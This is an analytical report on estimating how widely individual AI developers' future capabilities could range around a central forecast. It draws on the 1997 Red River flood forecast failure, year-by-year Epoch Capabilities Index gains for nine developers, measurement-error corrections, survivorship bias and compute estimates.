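# Forecasting how widely AI developers' future capabilities could range

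## What a forecast of spread says that an average does not

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give one central figure for the whole industry, such as the year in which machines will match people at most work, or the score that the best model will reach by next December. Safety and policy planners often need a forecast for a single developer, an organisation that trains its own advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. They also need to know the forecast's spread, which is how widely the possible outcomes range around the central figure. No established model estimates this spread for single AI developers. Forecasters have to estimate it from measured past results, findings from other industries and their own judgement, and they have to show which parts of the estimate come from which source. River forecasters have dealt with the same problem for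 longer, and one of their failures shows why it matters.

### The Red River flood of 1997

In late February 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two forecasts for the Red River's spring crest, its highest level, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. It forecast 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if the rest of the season brought normal amounts. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. City officials added a 3-foot buffer to the higher forecast and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). On April 18 the levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet, according to the National Weather Service's timetable. The river crested four days later at 54.35 feet. The flood caused about $3.6 billion in damage in and around the two towns.

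An error of just over 5 feet was not unusual. The National Research Council notes that forecasts of earlier floods there had missed by about 10 percent, which is about 5 feet on a forecast of 49. The National Weather Service could have calculated this typical error from its own records, but its outlooks gave only general cautions and no numerical measure of uncertainty. The agency acknowledges in *Forecasting Methodology*, a chapter of its review of the flood, that it also offered no scenario with more rain and snow than normal.

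Roger Pielke, a political scientist who interviewed local decision makers that May, found that people had supplied their own interpretations of the forecast. Some took 47.5 and 49 feet as the two ends of a range, while others took 49 as a maximum or as exact. Those who allowed for error estimated it at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet, according to the passage of his analysis in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*. The agency made matters worse by continuing to cite 49 feet until April 13, a week after a blizzard had dropped another one to three inches of precipitation on the basin.

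The town could not see how large its risk was. If forecast errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve and their typical size is 5 feet, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 27 percent. In Chicago magazine, the statistician Nate Silver put the chance of the river topping the levees at 35 percent. He gives their height as 51 feet, and the same rough calculation at that height yields 34 percent.

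Even these figures may have been too low. No one had ever measured the river above 48.8 feet, so the forecasters had to guess how the curve that converts flow into height continued beyond that point, and they guessed badly. Past errors are a weaker guide when a forecast goes beyond the range of past data, as a forecast of a developer's next record-setting model always does.

### Central forecast, quantile, interval and calibration

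The same forecast office now publishes a range. The National Weather Service issued its *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2026) on March 12. Forecasters ran a river model many times from current conditions, each time with the weather of a different past year, and ranked the resulting crests. They gave Grand Forks a 90 percent chance of a crest above 25.0 feet, a 50 percent chance of one above 32.8 feet and a 10 percent chance of one above 43.5 feet.

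These numbers illustrate most of the terms needed to describe a forecast of spread. The central forecast is the mean or median of the possible outcomes. Here it is the median, 32.8 feet, with half the probability on either side. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 90th percentile is 43.5 feet, because 90 percent of the probability lies below it. (The agency's table lists this figure under 10%, the chance of exceeding it.) A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The range from 25.0 to 43.5 feet is an 80 percent interval. Its top is 10.7 feet above the median and its bottom is 7.8 feet below, so it is lopsided. For a 90 percent interval, forecasters use the 5th and 95th percentiles, as *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) does.

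The standard deviation summarizes the spread in one number. It is the square root of the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. In a normal distribution, about 68 percent of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 percent within two.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Over many forecasts, 80 percent intervals should contain about 80 percent of outcomes. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) contrasts calibration with sharpness, the narrowness of a forecast. A forecast that puts all its probability on one point is as sharp as possible but probably poorly calibrated. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) describes tests in which the 95 percent intervals of one forecasting method, DeepNPTS, contained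 the true value only about 66 percent of the time.

The 1997 outlook does well on this test as a central forecast, but the town needed the 90th percentile. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another chapter of the flood review, reports on 12 outlooks for East Grand Forks from 1980 to 1997, including the one for the flood year. The river equalled or exceeded the higher figure in 6 of them, as expected if that figure is a median.

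### A threshold example

The same gap can appear in a forecast about AI. Suppose analysts expect one developer's best model to score 164 a year from now on a general capability scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Suppose they also think some dangerous ability begins at 170, 6 points above the central forecast. If the forecast follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is two standard deviations away and the chance of exceeding it is about 2 percent. If the standard deviation is 6, the threshold is one standard deviation away and the chance is about 16 percent.

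| Central forecast | Standard deviation | 80% prediction interval | Chance of 170 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 3 | 160.2 to 167.8 | 2% |
| 164 | 6 | 156.3 to 171.7 | 16% |
| 158 | 3 | 154.2 to 161.8 | under 0.01% |
| 158 | 6 | 150.3 to 165.7 | 2% |
| 173 | 3 | 169.2 to 176.8 | 84% |
| 173 | 6 | 165.3 to 180.7 | 69% |

The developers in the top two rows look identical if only their averages are compared, but the one with the wider range is seven times as likely to cross the threshold. Without the extra spread, the central forecast would have to rise from 164 to 167 to produce the same increase. In the bottom two rows, where the central forecast is already past the threshold, a wider range makes crossing it less likely because more of the probability falls below it.

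This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that outcomes follow a normal curve, which may be far from true for a developer whose year depends on one large training run. Without that assumption, if we know only that the mean is 164 and the standard deviation is 3, the chance of reaching 170 could be as high as 20 percent. With a standard deviation of 6, it could be as high as 50 percent. These limits come from Cantelli's inequality, which divides the variance by the sum of the variance and the squared distance from the mean to the threshold.

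The other assumption is that the threshold is exactly 170. Benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so the threshold is a guess. If the threshold has a standard deviation of 3, independent of the developer's results, the 2 percent becomes about 8 percent.

### Five kinds of variation

Discussions of AI use the word "uncertainty" for at least five quantities, and a number for one of them cannot stand in for another.

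The threshold example concerns one developer's possible range, meaning the results that developer could reach by a given date, as things stand today. Only one of those results will happen, so nobody can observe the range directly. Forecasters have to infer it, usually from the size of past forecast errors, as they could have done at Grand Forks.

Differences between developers are much easier to see, since anyone can compare current scores, but they don't show how predictable each developer's next year is. Two developers 10 points apart may each have a very predictable year ahead. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated variation between developers from variation within them for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark,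 by the computing power used in training, the period of release and the developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model.

The paper estimates that DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. Those at the 90th percentile turned computing power into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Based on the paper's estimate of how extra computing power affects performance, that difference is roughly equivalent to raising a score from 50 to 78 percent.

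The 41-fold gap shows that much uncertainty remains even when we know the developer, the date and the computing budget. It isn't a developer's range for next year, though, because the leftover variation includes small and specialised models that were never meant to be the developer's best.

The frontier is the most capable model publicly known at a given date, so its score is the maximum over all developers. If the leader falls behind, another developer can take its place, which means the frontier can be less uncertain than any one developer's results. Suppose five developers each have a central forecast of 164 with a standard deviation of 6, and their results are independent. The best of the five will score about 171 on average, with a standard deviation of only 4. An event that moves all of them together, such as a new training method that everyone adopts, weakens this effect. *A Rosetta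 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates the frontier three years ahead on its own scale and projects a gain twice as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5. The extrapolation doesn't show how far Meta or DeepSeek might be from the projected frontier.

Measurement error, the difference between a model's score and its actual ability, inflates apparent spread. If a developer's scores scatter around the forecasts with a standard deviation of 5, and independent measurement error has a standard deviation of 3, the scatter in real ability has a standard deviation of 4, because variances add (25 = 16 + 9). Poor measurement can also hide spread. A single benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it may miss even major differences between models. When every model scores near the maximum, all developers look similar and predictable.

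Disagreement among forecasters is a reason to widen a range. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions, but much of it remains when the definitions match. If one forecaster expects 161 and another 167, each with a standard deviation of 3, someone who trusts both equally should use a standard deviation of about 4.2.

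Agreement among forecasters does not prove that the range of possible outcomes is narrow. Everyone in Grand Forks had the same forecast of 49 feet. The Army Corps of Engineers was using a different curve for converting flow into height, which in hindsight gave a better estimate of the crest, but the forecast offices learned of it only after the flood. AI forecasting also has few forecasts that have come due, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and without those nobody can tell whose ranges have been wide enough.

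### What a predictor of spread would have to do

A predictor of spread is a fact observable today that goes with a wider or narrower range of later outcomes, whatever it does to the average. People easily mistake bad news for a predictor of this kind. The river outlooks show how the centre and the tail of a forecast can part company. In January 2026 the National Weather Service gave Grand Forks a median crest of 32.6 feet and a 95th percentile of 44.1. By March the median had moved by 0.2 feet, to 32.8, while the 95th percentile had risen by 3.3 feet, to 47.4. (The two outlooks cover different 90-day periods, so weather news alone may not explain the change.)

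Suppose a chip shortage lowers the central forecast for a developer from 164 to 158. If the developer keeps using the same methods with smaller models, the standard deviation may stay at 3, and the chance of reaching 170 falls almost to zero. If the shortage instead pushes the developer into untried methods and the standard deviation doubles, the chance of reaching 170 is 2 percent, the same as before the shortage, and the chance of a score below 152 rises to 16 percent. The shortage predicts lower results in both cases, but a wider range only in the second.

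Evidence that a trait predicts spread therefore has to measure how far results land both above and below the forecast. If developers with some trait always land 6 points below forecast, their forecasts are too high and should be lowered.

Five candidates seem worth examining. So far, the only support for each is a plausible mechanism, and some of these mechanisms could work in either direction.

- Access to computing power: a developer with chips to spare can repeat a failed training run, which should narrow its range, but it can also attempt a far larger model than before, which may widen it.
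- Export controls and other government restrictions: a single official decision can cut off or restore a developer's supply of chips, leaving it with two quite different futures.
- Staff departures and hiring: much of the knowledge of how to train a leading model may sit with a few people, and it moves when they do.
- Changes of leadership: a new head can cancel projects and reorder priorities, with results that may turn out much better or much worse than the old plan would have produced.
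- Concentrated research bets: a developer that puts most of its resources into one unproven method stands or falls with it, while one that backs several can offset a failure with a success.

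## Measuring how far developers' results have ranged from year to year

Forecasters need to know how much developers' results normally vary before asking why one developer's range is wider than another's. The public record is short, so any estimate is rough. From July 2024 to July 2026, the standard deviation of yearly gains across leading developers was 5 to 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about five months of progress at the frontier. This figure depends on how the index works, which day of the year is chosen for the comparison and which developers stay in the record.

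### How the index combines benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so no single test can follow a developer from 2023 to 2026. The ECI links tests through the models that have results on several of them. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the other test must be harder, and a newer model that does well on it must be more capable. The index expresses this with a curve:

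expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should go from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 48 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded results.

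The absolute scores have no meaning on their own, because Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. But Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point improvement is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the assumed curve, since a curve of another shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This is less of a problem when comparing developers in one year, whose scores are fairly close together, than when comparing 2023 with 2026.

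The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. If a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking effort, the index takes the highest. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results and everything released before 2023.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, does not assume any relationship between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance. Otherwise, using the index to test whether access to computing power predicts spread would be circular. Google DeepMind, one of the developers on the list, funded the paper, and some of the company's researchers worked on it. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, according to its *Overview*.

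### What the intervals mean

Epoch AI's list of September 1, 2026 gives most models a score and a 90 percent interval. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, scores 154.3, with an interval from 152.1 to 156.6. The interval reflects the uncertainty in estimating an existing model's capability from its benchmark results. A prediction interval for Meta's next model would have to be much wider.

Epoch AI calculated the intervals in the September list with a bootstrap, refitting the index many times on resampled data to see how much each score moved. It has since switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a wide range of possible capabilities and calculates how probable each is, given the results. The score is now the mean of that distribution, and the interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites better-justified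 uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval in either version because their scores fix the scale, and every other interval is relative to them.

The new method models the scatter of benchmark results with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9 percent before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value affects the results.

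Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a model's score can change when others are added to the data. In an older edition, built on 147 models and 39 benchmarks, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 134.9. In the September 2026 edition, the same model scores 140.6. Combining Moonshot's 2025 score from the older edition with its 2026 score from the newer one would give a yearly gain of 22.5 points instead of 16.8. All scores in a comparison should therefore come from one edition.

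### Yearly gains, 2023 to 2026

The table below is based on each developer's best released model as of July 31 of each year, using only the September 2026 list. Besides the developers already mentioned, it includes the French company Mistral, xAI (which makes the Grok models), and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot. A dash means the list has no model from that developer by that date.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain 2023–24 | Gain 2024–25 | Gain 2025–26 |
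|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 128.8 | 147.5 | 161.7 | 2.6 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Google | 114.7 | 127.2 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Anthropic | 119.5 | 130.0 | 143.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 129.0 | 133.0 | 154.3 | 15.4 | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek | – | 124.6 | 142.0 | 154.4 | – | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Alibaba | – | 125.3 | 144.8 | 153.6 | – | 19.4 | 8.8 |
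| Mistral | – | 127.5 | 135.3 | 142.5 | – | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| xAI | – | – | 146.9 | 153.9 | – | – | 7.0 |
| Moonshot | – | – | 140.6 | 157.3 | – | – | 16.8 |
| Mean gain | | | | | 10.2 | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| Standard deviation | | | | | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, a standard deviation of 5.4 points corresponds to 4.6 months of progress, and one of 6.1 points to 5.2 months.

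These estimates come from very few developers. If gains follow a normal curve, a standard deviation of 5.4 across nine developers is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3.6 to 10.3. Meta alone has a large effect on the estimates. Without it, those for the last two years are 4.6 and 4.7.

The results also depend on using July 31 as the cutoff for each year. DeepSeek's 2026 score comes from a model released that day, and a cutoff one day earlier would have reduced its gain for the year from 12.4 points to 7.3. Alibaba released a better model on August 2, which would have raised its gain from 8.8 points to 11.7. Moving the cutoff to August 31 changes the standard deviation from 6.1 to 6.4 for 2024–25 and from 5.4 to 4.7 for 2025–26, so I would not draw conclusions from a difference of less than a point between two years.

 

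### Subtracting measurement error

Some of the scatter comes from measurement error. A 90 percent interval in a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the width of each score's interval by 3.29 gives the standard deviation of that score's error. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors in both.

For Meta in 2025–26, the earlier score, from Llama 4 Maverick, has an interval 6.5 points wide and a standard error of 2.0. The later score, from Muse Spark 1.1, has an interval 4.5 points wide and a standard error of 1.4. The squares of these errors sum to an error variance of 5.8, so Meta's gain of 21.3 points has a standard error of 2.4. Across the nine developers, the average error variance is 4.1 and the variance of the gains is 29.0. Subtracting the first from the second leaves a variance of 24.9, or a standard deviation of 5.0 points.

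| Period | Developers | Variance of gains | Error variance | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 4 | 29.9 | 20.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 2024–25 | 7 | 37.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 2025–26 | 9 | 29.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Measurement error could explain about 70 percent of the variance in 2023–24. The main source of this error is Google's score for 2023, because the interval for its PaLM 2 model runs from 106.0 to 127.1. The estimate of spread is therefore based on the last two years.

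This correction assumes that errors are normal and independent, and neither is quite true. Many intervals are lopsided, such as that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scores 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Errors may also be common to several models, for instance if the benchmarks that separate today's best models all exaggerate progress. A common error widens every interval but moves all the developers together, so the correction subtracts too much. Errors that favour one developer and that the intervals miss, such as those caused by training aimed at particular benchmarks, make it subtract too little.

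### From many developers to one

The standard deviation across developers can serve as the range for one developer only if a forecaster could not have known in advance which would gain most. Past gains were a poor guide. A forecast that each of the seven developers with a full record would repeat its 2024–25 gain the following year would have been off by 9.2 points (the square root of the average squared error). A forecast that all seven would gain 14.2 points, the 2024–25 average, would have been off by only 5.2. Only Mistral gained about the same amount in both years.

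The swings also partly cancelled out. The gains over both years together had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with the roughly 8.2 expected if the two years had been independent. Meta went from the smallest gain to the largest, and its two-year total of 25.4 points was close to the average of 27.3. Developers that fall behind may find it easier to catch up, or the timing of releases may shift a gain from one year into the next. Seven developers are too few to tell. In both cases, the usual method of multiplying a one-year range by the square root of two may make a two-year range too wide.

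Comparing developers within the same year leaves out shocks that affect all of them. Before reasoning models, the frontier had been rising by about 6 points a year. A forecaster in July 2024 who expected every developer to gain 6 points would have missed by 9.9 points on average, calculated the same way, mostly because nearly every developer gained more. A range for one developer has to allow for such shocks on top of the 5 to 6 points.

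The frontier may have moved unexpectedly again since the summer. Epoch AI's September trend projected a frontier score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174. This is 11.5 points above Anthropic's July score, a typical year's gain in a few months, although the change of method may account for part of the difference.

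### Months behind the frontier

Forecasters can also measure how many months a developer is behind the frontier, which is the time since the frontier first reached the level of the developer's best current model. The record holder's lag is zero. The next table gives each developer's smallest and largest lag between January 1, 2025 and July 31, 2026, calculated from the same list. Moonshot's data starts in July 2025.

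| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Lag on July 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Google | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | 1.1 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Moonshot | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Meta | 4.6 | 18.8 | 7.6 |
| Mistral | 7.7 | 19.5 | 19.4 |

A developer's lag usually grows by one month every month between releases, then drops in a single day. Meta had the largest drop. On April 7, 2026, its best model was Llama 4 Maverick, which was a year old and 18.8 months behind. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 19.5 points higher and cut the lag to 4.6 months. Changes in Meta's staff and leadership during the intervening year may be one reason. A forecast for "April 2026" would have needed two widely separated outcomes, one for before the release and one for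 after it.

Lags are easy to explain to planners and remove much of the industry's common movement, but they have drawbacks as a forecast target. The five developers at 7.6 months have the same lag despite scores ranging from 153.6 to 154.6, because the frontier passed that whole range with one release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. A lag cannot fall below zero, so it does not show how far a leader might pull ahead. It also exaggerates small score differences when the frontier is moving slowly. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was 3 points below the frontier but nearly 14 months behind, because GPT-4 had passed its level in March 2023. At the frontier's recent pace, a 3-point gain would take less than three months.

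### Time horizons

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. If that still holds, a developer that scores one standard deviation above its central forecast could have models that handle tasks about twice as long as expected.

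Time horizons make the spread easier to picture, but the record covers too few developers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and found time horizons for 26 closed systems but none for the 35 open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A comparison based on time horizons would therefore leave out much of the evidence on developers such as DeepSeek.

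Changes to the test can also alter the apparent spread. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test, and estimated that two models one doubling apart on the old version are 1.21 doublings apart on the new one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The spread in doublings would have stayed the same if the new version had multiplied every result by the same factor.

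### Gaps between releases and unreleased models

A developer's yearly gain depends on both what it can build and when it chooses to release it. On July 31, 2026, Google's best-scoring model was more than five months old, while DeepSeek's had been released that day. Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 2.5 points above Google's previous best.

Differences in how long developers hold back finished models could add considerably to the scatter. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, a standard deviation of two months in those delays would add 2.3 points of scatter to each July's scores and, if the delays in successive years are independent, 3.3 points to the yearly gains. Removing it from the 2025–26 figure of 5.0 would leave 3.7. The two months are only an illustration, since developers do not publish their internal schedules.

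Even when a developer scores its unreleased models, outsiders can't simply add the results to the table. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a web page about the research group. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The page also says that Epoch AI and METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but the September list has no score for that model. If it was stronger than Anthropic's public models at the time, the table of lags overstates how far behind Anthropic was.

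Planners therefore have to decide which models to forecast. Someone preparing for misuse by the public can forecast released models, but someone worried about accidents inside a developer has to forecast its best internal model. The public record provides only delayed and irregular evidence of that model's capabilities.

### The choice of benchmarks

The ECI summarizes general capability, but a developer can be stronger or weaker in particular fields. Epoch AI notes that a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 in general capability. If a developer moved its effort from mathematics to coding, its results in both fields might change a lot while its general score barely changed.

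This matters most for the abilities that worry safety planners. The benchmarks behind the general index include almost nothing on cybersecurity, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 tests to calculate a separate cyber score. The standard deviation of 5 to 6 points applies only to the general index. The spread in cyber capability could be larger or smaller, and forecasters would have to measure it separately.

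The mix of tests in the index also keeps changing. Seven newly added benchmarks began to feed into it in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If new tests happen to suit one developer's methods, that developer's score may rise relative to the others.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap to closed models look too small. Tuning that inflated a developer's scores by the same amount every year would not affect its measured yearly gains, but if the developer starts tuning harder, the extra points look like progress. Epoch AI runs many evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but cannot remove the effect of tuning.

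### Developers that disappear from the record

Calculating a developer's yearly gain requires the index to include that developer at both ends of the year. Stability AI's last entry in the September list dates from July 2023, Baichuan's from September 2023 and 01.AI's from March 2024. All three are missing from the table of gains, which covers developers that kept releasing competitive models. This survivorship bias makes the spread look narrower than it was.

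Counting the three missing developers as having gained nothing in 2024–25 raises that year's standard deviation from 6.1 to 8.5 points. Zero is a harsh assumption, because a developer may have kept improving but dropped off the list because Epoch AI lacked the four benchmark results it requires. Microsoft and Amazon have no entry later than December 2024, which doesn't show that they stopped working on AI. NVIDIA's score rose from 107.2 in February 2024 to 143.1 in June 2026, with no entries in between.

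The record also omits any bad years before a developer's first entry. Moonshot first appears in July 2025 with a model that was already within 7 points of the frontier. Companies that tried to reach that level and failed never appear. A forecaster who picks today's leading developers and looks back at their results will therefore see fewer failures than one who picked the leading developers of 2023 and followed them forward.

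Omitting developers that drop out mainly affects the lower half of the range. Those developers will not cross a dangerous capability threshold, so omitting them matters less for estimating the risk of a surprising advance than for making plans that depend on a particular developer keeping up.

### Can such records support a forecast?

Costa raises a more basic objection in an audit of evidence up to August 12, 2026. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Only 7 of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. These gaps are not random, because they depend on what developers choose to disclose.

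The table of yearly gains doesn't depend on compute estimates, so this gap doesn't affect it. The gap is a more serious problem for any attempt to explain the gains by access to computing power, because the data are missing for many of the developers nearest the frontier.

Costa also warns against joining an old benchmark to its replacement as if both used the same scale. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope linking the two was 0.98 on the logit scale, which corresponds to the curve used in the ECI. With raw percentages it was 1.31, and with logarithms 1.98. Depending on the scale, the same systems can seem about equally spread out on both tests or almost twice as spread out on the newer one. The ECI handles this better than a simple splice would because it fits old and new benchmarks together through the models they have in common, but its spread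 still depends on the curve it assumes.

The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence comes from too few independent sources. In Costa's sample, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results, or 73 percent, came from METR's programme. Allowing for this concentration, the sample was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. The yearly gains have a similar weakness because, although the underlying benchmarks come from many places, every score is calculated with Epoch AI's statistical model. No second programme has measured the same developers over the same years in a way that could confirm the 5 to 6 points.

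Costa's sample is hand-picked, so its percentages describe that sample rather than all evidence on AI. In the audit, Costa asks forecasters to specify the exact quantity, the test version, the missing data and the dependence between sources, and then to check past forecasts against results. Costa does not argue that forecasting is impossible.

The largest swings remain despite these objections. Meta's gain rose by 17 points from one year to the next, several times the measurement error in either gain. The spread also stays at several points a year after moving the comparison date by a month or excluding Meta. There is not yet comparable evidence that one developer has a wider range than another, because each has at most three yearly gains, and the earliest are mostly noise.

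## Access to computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of the five candidate predictors to measure, because chips use electricity and cost money, and both the electricity use and the spending show up in public documents. Forecasters need to separate how much compute a developer has from how secure its supply is. One developer may run a huge fleet of rented chips that the owner can take back in three months, while another owns a small fleet outright. A larger fleet could narrow or widen the range of a developer's possible future capabilities, but an insecure supply mostly adds ways to fall short.

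### What a developer can do with more compute

To see how repeated attempts affect the range, suppose a single attempt at a new model would score 164 on the ECI on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the developer releases the best of four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the best one will score about 170 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. But attempts by one team are usually correlated because they use much the same data and methods. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 5.2, close to the 6 for a single attempt.

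A narrower range of this kind should not reassure anyone worried about a dangerous threshold. The whole range has moved up, so with four independent attempts the chance of reaching 170 rises from 16 to 50 percent.

Developers also use compute to test ideas before committing to them. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the value of such experiments with a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

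research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a developer loses half its research compute and its labour stays the same, progress slows by 27 percent. A developer that would have gained 14 ECI points in a year would instead gain about 4 fewer, a difference smaller than the usual standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. This conversion is rough because it assumes that ECI points rise in proportion to research progress, and Tadepalli presents the formula as only one way to model the relationship.

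Larger training runs could instead widen the range of developers' future capabilities. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

### Estimates for five US developers

Epoch AI (2026) estimates how much compute five US developers use for research, training and serving customers. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which are the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations to an H100's. For example, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The table gives median estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

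| Developer | End of 2024 | 90% interval | End of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 276–485 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 214–775 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 145–298 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta | 248 | 124–480 | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 171–237 | 615 | 551–700 |

Developers rarely publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each developer has from other evidence. It gives every uncertain input a range, draws values from those ranges many times and calculates the number of chips each time.

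The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the power added each year into chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling around that time. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

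The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power is a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their AI laboratories get only part of them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that 69 percent of them were installed and running, and that DeepMind used 46 percent of those. The range for DeepMind's share is 32 to 67 percent. The corresponding range for Meta's laboratory is even wider, at 33 to 81 percent, and Epoch AI admits that it is rough. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Colossus data centres near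 Memphis. (The documentation gives a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000.)

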